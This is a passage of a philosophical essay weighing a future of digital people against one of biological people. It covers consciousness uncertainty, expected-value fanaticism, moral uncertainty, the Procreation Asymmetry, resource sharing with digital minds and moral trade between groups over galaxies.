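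A universe without consciousness would also look like a success. Its inhabitants would write love letters, celebrate birthdays and say, if asked, that life was wonderful. Humanity might get there gradually, as people uploaded themselves one by one and each copy assured the relatives that it felt fine, until no conscious being was left to notice the mistake.

Desire theories imply that such a universe could still contain a great deal of welfare. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that a computer could have welfare without experience, though Caviola and Saad suspect that the respondents overlooked some arguments for this possibility.

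It would obviously help to find out whether digital people are conscious before creating trillions of them. Surprisingly, the expected total gives us little reason to wait for the answer. Suppose p is 50% and the gap is 1,000, and count the biological universe as one unit. Building the digital universe immediately has an expected value of 500 units. If a perfect test were available, the civilisation could build the digital universe when the result was positive and the biological one when it was negative, for an expected value of

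0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1 = 500.5.

The test would remove a 50% risk of an empty universe but raise the expected value by only a thousandth. It could never add more than one unit, because the worst mistake it prevents is leaving the universe empty when it could have held biological beings. The test is most useful near the threshold. If p is 0.1%, it raises the expected value from 1 unit to almost 2.

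Anyone who thinks avoiding an empty universe is worth a long delay must therefore care about something besides the expected total, such as the risk of ending up with nothing. They could reduce this risk by giving some resources to each kind of being, but the choice here is between filling the universe with one kind or the other.

### Tiny probabilities of vast value

If p is 0.2% and the gap is 1,000, the digital universe has twice the expected total of the biological one but a 99.8% chance of being empty. Many people would think it crazy to choose the digital universe. Forethought describes a more extreme choice, between a guaranteed paradise confined to our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. A total utilitarian who ranks options by expected value would judge the gamble vastly better, and Forethought acknowledges that this can seem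 fanatical.

Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that it is hard to reject such long shots without accepting something else that seems crazy. We can apply their series of trades to the biological universe. Suppose we have that universe for certain, and someone offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten times its total welfare and a 0.1% chance of extinction. That seems a good trade. Each further trade multiplies the possible total by ten and the chance of getting it by 0.999. After 23,000 trades, the possible total is unimaginably large, but the chance of getting it is only about one in ten billion. If each trade was an improvement, the last gamble seems better than the certainty we started with.

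One response is to accept this conclusion. Beckstead and Thomas call such a view reckless because, however large a certain good is, the view ranks some tiny chance of a greater good above it. Ranking gambles by expected total welfare is reckless in this sense. Someone who ranked them this way would give up a happy civilisation for a promise that was very unlikely to come true, provided the promised welfare was large enough.

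We could instead refuse one of the trades. This means that at some point no additional benefit, however large, would make up for a slightly lower chance of success, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Views that put a ceiling on value are timid. With the formula N/(N + K) and K at ten billion people, we would accept the first three trades, which bring the population to ten trillion, the same as in the digital universe. We would refuse the fourth, which lowers the chance of success from about 99.7% to 99.6%, even if it offered a billion billion times as many happy people, because the third trade already brings the value to 99.9% of the maximum and too little is left to gain.

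Ignoring all chances below some limit, such as one in a million, is also timid. Eventually a trade would lower the chance from just above the limit to just below it. We would have to refuse that trade whatever it offered, although we had accepted thousands of others that reduced the chance by the same proportion.

The remaining option is to say that each gamble is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first. This means rejecting transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Someone who rejects it might pay for every trade in the series and then pay again to return to the first gamble.

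These drawbacks are serious, but they don't oblige us to choose the digital universe when p is just above the threshold. The trades in the paradox are very favorable, since each offers ten times the welfare for a 0.1% cut in probability. Ten equal trades can also take us from the certain biological universe to a 0.2% chance of the digital one, but each of them only doubles the welfare and nearly halves the chance. A cautious person can refuse the first of these ten trades without being timid.

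The effect of caution again depends on the size of the gap. The table gives the smallest p that would justify choosing the digital universe under different ways of ranking gambles.

| Ranking gambles by | Gap of 260 | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | 0.4% | 0.1% | One in 10¹⁵ |
| Expected square root of the total | 6% | 3% | About one in 30 million |
| Expected total, ignoring chances below 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
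| Expected bounded value, K = 10 billion | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Someone who thinks the digital people have a 90% chance of being conscious would choose the digital universe in every case, so tiny probabilities are mainly a problem for sceptics. For a biological naturalist who puts that chance at 1%, the expected total is still higher for the digital universe, even with the modest gap of 260. If they think this absurd, they have a reason to adopt one of the more cautious rules, but they must also accept what that rule implies for other gambles.

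### Uncertainty about theories of value

The last row of the table uses a different theory of value from the first, and most people who have studied the subject aren't certain which theory is right. They could treat this uncertainty like uncertainty about consciousness and average over the theories. Moorhouse and MacAskill try this in the Forethought essay with three utilitarian views, which they assume are equally likely. The modest paradise in their table is the one confined to our solar system.

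| View | Best feasible future | Modest paradise | Extinction | Worst feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded | 1 | 0.0001 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above and below | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −1 |
| Bounded above only | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | −10,000 |

The average value of the paradise is

(0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.533.

A gamble between the best feasible future and extinction would therefore need about a 53% chance of success to be as good as the paradise. Under the unbounded view alone, a 0.01% chance would be enough, but the two bounded views together outweigh that view.

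This result depends on the assumption that the difference between extinction and the best future is equally important on all three views, because the table sets extinction at 0 and the best future at 1 on each. None of the views implies this. Each view lets us compare the sizes of differences between futures, just as we can tell that one rise in temperature is twice as large as another in either Celsius or Fahrenheit. But it doesn't determine how large any of those differences is by the standards of another view.

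Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore compare the views in pairs. The unbounded view and the view that is bounded only above both count suffering without limit, so it is natural to suppose that they agree about how bad the worst future is. To make them agree, we multiply every number in the unbounded row by 10,000. The best future is then worth 10,000 on that view and the paradise is worth 1. The two bounded views seem to agree about the difference between extinction and the best future, so we leave their rows alone. The averages are now

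best future: (10,000 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 3,334

paradise: (1 + 0.8 + 0.8) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.87.

The paradise's relative value falls from 0.533 to about 0.0003. A 0.03% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, would be as good as a guaranteed paradise. The probabilities of the three theories haven't changed, nor has what each implies on its own.

If we instead scale the views so that they agree about the difference between the worst and the best future, the same table gives the paradise a relative value of about 0.4. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to this method, and to the one that gave 0.533, because both make a theory's influence depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we can affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Someone who fixed the best future at 1 would then have had to give the unbounded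 view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices about futures of a known size. It would be absurd to ignore a theory that values scale because the universe turned out to be larger.

They also consider a statistical method that gives each view the same typical spread of value across possible futures. They compare two policies to see how much the choice of method matters. The safer policy has a 90% chance of the modest paradise, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The more ambitious one has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia.

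| Way of putting the views on one scale | Comparison of the two policies |
|---|---|
| Equal difference between extinction and the best future | Safer policy far better; ambitious policy much worse than extinction |
| Equal typical spread of value | Safer policy slightly better |
| Comparison in pairs | Ambitious policy far better |

If the dystopia is the worst feasible future, the first method, applied to the numbers in the earlier table, gives the safer policy an average value of about 0.53 and the ambitious one about −333. Comparing the views in pairs gives about 167 for the safer policy and 1,667 for the ambitious one. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't claim to have settled which method is right, but they think the more plausible ones give the unbounded view greater influence in choices between futures better than extinction.

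That influence brings back the problem of tiny probabilities. Suppose a woman is 99% sure that value has a ceiling and gives the unbounded view a 1% chance. If she compares the views in pairs, the paradise has a relative value of about 0.008, so she should give up a guaranteed paradise for a 1% chance of the best future. Her choice then depends on a theory she considers almost certainly false, because so much is at stake if it is true. If she instead fixes extinction at 0 and the best future at 1, the paradise's relative value is about 0.79, and she should keep it.

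Suppose someone in the running example is also unsure which theory is right. They give equal chances to the total view, on which the biological universe is worth 0.001 of the digital one, and to the bounded view with K at ten billion, on which it is worth about 0.5. If the digital universe is worth the same on both views, the biological universe is worth about 0.25 of it on average, and they should choose the digital one only if p, the chance that digital people are conscious, is above 25%. If the biological universe is worth the same on both views, the digital universe is worth 1,000 times as much on one and twice as much on the other. The average is 501 times as much, so the threshold for p falls to 0.2%. A person who thinks p is 10% should therefore choose the biological universe under the first assumption and the digital universe under the second.

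## Dividing resources between biological and digital beings

Someone convinced that the digital universe is better still has to decide what to do about it. A civilisation has to decide whether to create efficient digital people and, once they exist, how to share energy and matter with them. Shulman and Bostrom treat these as separate questions, and a person can answer one on utilitarian grounds and the other on quite different grounds.

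### Whether to create efficient digital beings

On the total view, leaving a galaxy empty when it could hold trillions of happy digital people is an enormous loss. Other views deny that it is a loss. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that "morality is about making people happy, not making happy people". *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (Frick 2014) defends the Procreation Asymmetry, a principle that Narveson was the first to discuss. On this principle, we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be worse than nothing, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be good. If this is right, a civilisation does nothing wrong by settling the galaxies with biological people or leaving them empty.

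Many people find the asymmetry obvious. Frick quotes John Broome, who argued against it for almost fifteen years and admits that he still finds it intuitive. Broome points out that when we judge whether to make a road safer, we ignore the welfare of all the descendants of the people we save, although it usually far exceeds that of the people themselves.

Frick explains the asymmetry by comparing welfare with promises. We have a reason to keep any promise we make, but no reason to make promises just to keep them. Similarly, he thinks our reasons to make people happy depend on those people existing. Aaron (2022) argues that analogies of this kind fail. One reason for doubt is that nobody gains merely because the world contains one more kept promise, whereas a happy life contains much that the person living it is glad to have.

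Shulman and Bostrom object to a stricter view, on which we have duties only to people who already exist, because it implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that we can deny that creating happy people is good without accepting this stricter view, as Frick's theory does. A climate policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century it will have produced an entirely different population. Frick holds that if we are going to create somebody anyway, we have a reason to create the person who would be better off. That gives us a reason to limit climate change, but it doesn't favour either of our universes, because everyone in both has a welfare of 100.

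The asymmetry can reverse the ranking. Suppose one person in a thousand is miserable in each universe. The biological universe then has ten million miserable people and the digital one ten billion. If happy lives are no reason to create a population, the digital universe is a thousand times worse, and an empty universe is better than either. Some philosophers avoid this conclusion by saying that happy lives can offset miserable ones but have no value beyond that. Shulman and Bostrom note that, on such a view, it could be very important to create enough happy super-beneficiaries to keep the total above zero.

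On a milder version of the asymmetry, we have some reason to create happy people, but a much weaker one than our reason to benefit existing people. If a new person's welfare counted for a thousandth as much, creating the ten trillion digital people would be only as good as giving 100 units to each of ten billion existing people. But when both populations are merely possible, the discount applies equally to both, so the ratio is still 0.001.

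The philosopher Nicholas Agar gives a different reason for not creating such beings. According to Shulman and Bostrom, he argues that humans have a moral reason to oppose the creation of "posthumans" whose status, power and capacity for welfare exceed ours, because their claims to scarce resources would override our own and we might have to give up everything. Parents reason similarly when they decide not to have another child because they couldn't then look after the children they have.

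This argument requires that digital people would have an overriding claim to resources once they existed, and that we have no equally strong reason to create them. A total utilitarian accepts that they would have this claim but thinks the gain to them outweighs our loss. Someone who believes in property rights may see no reason to create digital people, but will deny that they could claim everything we own. The argument therefore suits someone who is utilitarian about sharing resources and indifferent to creating happy people. That combination is consistent, but I doubt many people hold it.

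Agar's argument is also weaker for the distant future if it rests on duties to existing people. Creating digital people now would change which humans are born later. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the humans of some later generation who lost out to digital people would owe their own existence to the decision to create digital people.

### Sharing with digital beings that already exist

Once digital people exist, doubts about creating them no longer settle how to divide resources. Shulman and Bostrom write that, under simple utilitarianism and assuming everyone complies, we should transfer all resources to the super-beneficiaries and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful". In the running example, the resources that keep one biological person alive for a year would keep a thousand digital people alive for the same time. The utilitarian conclusion holds even if no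 more digital people are created, because existing ones can use extra hardware to run faster and so fit more life into each year.

Deontological theories hold that some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. They usually treat giving away our own possessions as admirable but optional, and taking other people's possessions as wrong. The forum post raises doubt about whether deontologists can avoid the demand to give, citing a paper which argues that one such theory, contractualism, requires us to give as much as utilitarianism does. But the post suggests that digital people's claims would probably be weaker if they would not die or suffer without our resources.

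Many digital minds might not be secure. Shulman and Bostrom expect that cheap copying could drive wages down to the cost of running a digital mind, and that owners might routinely delete older minds to make room for newer ones. A digital person who will be deleted next week unless somebody pays for the electricity has an urgent claim to resources under almost any theory of how to divide them.

Property rights also give humans less protection than they seem to. They cover only what people already own, and nobody owns distant galaxies. If digital people could vote, they would soon be a huge majority, and democratic principles would entitle them to change the rules of property and taxation.

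### Replacing what already exists

The utilitarian verdict also faces an objection about replacement. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. He says that a curator who happily destroys a fine statue to make a slightly better one from its marble mistreats it as a mere "vessel of aesthetic value" (quoted in Nebel 2022, *Conservatisms about the Valuable*). Similarly, someone who would let ten billion people die to make room for ten trillion others seems to treat the ten billion as vessels of welfare.

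Nebel thinks that Cohen's principle covers too much. It would give us a reason to keep a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one instead, and to preserve chalk drawings on a pavement for as long as possible. Nebel proposes that we should preserve things that are worth caring about for their own sake, when and because their survival is good for them. A living woman is better off if her life continues. But Nebel and many other philosophers hold that being created does not make anyone better off than if they had never existed. On this view, concern for people's good gives us a reason to keep her alive but no reason to create a thousand others in her place.

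Utilitarians and their allies have tried to explain Cohen's examples without his bias. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that they can count a statue's history as part of its value, so a new statue may not be better. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the bias on the pain of losing things we are attached to. A utilitarian could include that pain in the total, but only extraordinary pain would outweigh a thousandfold gain.

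The size of the gain is a problem for Cohen too. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* notes, his bias towards existing things isn't absolute, and the new statue is only somewhat better than the old one. Replacing the biological people would destroy at most 10¹² units of welfare and create 10¹⁵, which a moderate bias wouldn't forbid. Anyone who thinks the replacement would be monstrous is probably also relying on the wrongness of killing.

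Neither the bias nor the prohibition on killing covers future biological people. When a civilisation chooses whether biological or digital people will live around an unsettled star, neither population exists yet, so there is nobody to preserve. Digital people could even gradually replace biological people on Earth without any victims. If everyone alive today lived a long and comfortable life but had no children, nobody would die early to make room for the digital population.

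To object to this, we would have to say that humanity itself is an existing thing worth keeping. *On the survival of humanity* (Frick, 2017) considers the view that we should sustain humanity because it is valuable in itself, and not just to increase the number of happy lives. That would be a reason to have some biological descendants, but not to fill the universe with them.

### Two meanings of equal treatment

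Shulman and Bostrom use a universal basic income to show how hard it would be to share resources fairly with digital people. Suppose a government uses taxes to pay everyone an income because machines have taken over human work. There are ten billion biological people and ten trillion digital people. A year of life costs 1,000 credits for a biological person and one credit for a digital person, and the government has 20 trillion credits to spend each year.

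| Rule | Credits per biological person | Credits per digital person | Life for each biological person | Life for each digital person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 2 | 2 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| Equal benefits | 1,000 | 1 | 1 year | 1 year |
| Most life for the money | 0 | 2 | None | 2 years |

With equal payments, a digital person can run at double speed and live two years in one, while a biological person with no other income soon starves. With equal benefits, everyone lives for a year, but half of the money goes to a thousandth of the population. The government can't equalize both payments and benefits unless digital and biological people have the same living costs. The last rule counts every year of life equally, whoever lives it, and gives biological people nothing.

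The forum post argues that a higher income for humans is not necessarily unjust discrimination. Many governments pay disability benefits to people with greater needs, and few people think this is unfair to everyone else. The comparison is a good reply to a demand for equal payments.

But equal benefits don't solve the problem of copying. If the digital population doubled ten times and the budget stayed the same, everyone would also get only about 17 hours of life. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that humans could avoid this only if the government favoured them over digital people, limited digital reproduction or did some of both.

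We might accept limits on our own reproduction, even though they seem to attack a basic freedom, if we could reproduce as fast as digital beings. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would probably set quotas or require parents to set aside enough money to support each child. If people could copy themselves before an election, the law might make them share their vote with their copies. These rules wouldn't discriminate by substrate, because they would apply to anyone who could reproduce that fast.

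### Three policies

We can also ask how to divide all resources between the two groups, rather than what each person should receive. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%. On the total view, the last policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They suggest that from an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because a digital economy would be so rich.

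| Policy | Value on the total view | Value from an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|
| All to humans | 0.001 | 1 |
| All to digital people | 1 | 0 |
| 99.99% to digital people, 0.01% to humans | 0.9999 | At least 0.9 |
| Coin toss between the first two | About 0.5 | 0.5 |

Both sides should prefer the compromise to a coin toss in which the winner gets everything. Shulman and Bostrom also recommend it to people who aren't sure which side is right.

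A complaint in the forum post is that the 90% figure has no explanation. The figure is presumably based on the idea that additional resources benefit people less as they get richer. To test the figure, suppose that the human population stays at ten billion and that each tenfold increase in a person's power supply adds the same amount of welfare, starting from zero welfare at 1 kilowatt.

| Total resources | Power per human with everything | Power per human with 0.01% | Share of welfare that humans keep |
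|---|---|---|---|
| Human energy use in 2024 | 2,000 W | 0.2 W | None, since everyone dies |
| One star like the Sun | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ W | 3.8 × 10¹² W | 71% |
| 10²² stars | 3.8 × 10³⁸ W | 3.8 × 10³⁴ W | 89% |

On these assumptions, 90% is about right for a civilisation that has spread across the reachable universe, but 0.01% of what humanity uses today would be too little for humanity to survive on. The post also mentions Bostrom's earlier suggestion that people might find new ways to be happy that take very large amounts of resources, in which case they would lose more by accepting the small share.

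Making the compromise last may be harder than agreeing on it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital people who want to protect the human share. Designing people to accept our privileges sounds sinister, and we would worry about parents who engineered obedient children. Shulman and Bostrom reply that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, whereas parents can leave a child's to nature. They add that a mind designed without hidden conflicting desires need not suffer from being loyal. This answers the worry about inner conflict, but if the terms were unfair, designing people to accept them would hardly make them fair.

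### Dividing the galaxies

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes a much larger bargain. In its example, most people want a future we would recognise as a good human society, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority gets the Milky Way, and the utilitarians get every other galaxy they can reach.

The utilitarians give up only one of the roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies they could have had. The majority may lose an even smaller share if it holds a bounded view of the difference humanity makes. Under the bounded formula used earlier, with K set to ten billion people, a Milky Way with ten billion happy people around each star falls short of the maximum value by about two parts in a trillion. Forethought calls such exchanges moral trade because each side trades to make the world better by its own standards.

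The bargain works because the two sides value additional galaxies so differently. Forethought suggests that even a small minority could obtain most of the galaxies through trade, just as a collector with a modest share of the world's wealth might buy most of the surviving coins depicting Julius Caesar. A patient utilitarian could offer nearby stars, or earlier access to resources, to people who would care more about those than about distant galaxies, and receive the distant galaxies in exchange.

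Now suppose the group that wants biological people also values them without limit, so that twice as many are always twice as good. Each group starts with ten billion galaxies. If the first group gives the utilitarians a billion galaxies, it loses a tenth of the value it expected, and the utilitarians gain about a tenth. No transfer of galaxies in either direction makes both sides better off. Both still have a reason to avoid fighting, because it would waste resources, but a peaceful split gives each side only about half of what it wanted.

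Forethought allows that two such groups could sometimes use the same resources for both aims. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom might create beings who have plenty of both. But this is unlikely to work when each side wants the most efficient version of one thing. For example, a mind can't run both entirely on neurons and entirely on chips. Trade could still help if the groups needed different materials, as they would if biological people needed rocky planets and digital people could manage without them.

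Similar values can make a bargain harder to reach. Forethought imagines two people who both care about worship but believe in different gods, and a third who cares mainly about the environment. Either believer can probably gain more by trading with the environmentalist than with the other believer. Similarly, two groups of hedonists who disagree about whether chips can feel pleasure would compete for every star, even though they agree about nearly everything else in ethics.

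The timing of a bargain also matters. People who still lack ordinary comforts may gladly give up distant galaxies to get them. Forethought warns that once people are immensely rich, their remaining desires may be for things they always want more of, so a small share will no longer satisfy them.

Threats are a more serious danger than a failed bargain. Suppose one group cares about suffering in digital minds and another doesn't. The second group could threaten to create millions of tormented minds unless the first hands over its galaxies. If the first group refuses and the second carries out the threat, the world may be much worse than if they had never met. If a joule spent on torment did a thousand times as much harm as a joule spent on happiness does good, threats carried out with 0.1% of all resources would cancel the value of everything else.

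Forethought thinks preventing such threats is worth a large sacrifice, but isn't sure that groups with different values could agree on and maintain a legal system that reliably did so. Even if nobody carried out a threat, people with the right values might be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to people with fewer scruples.
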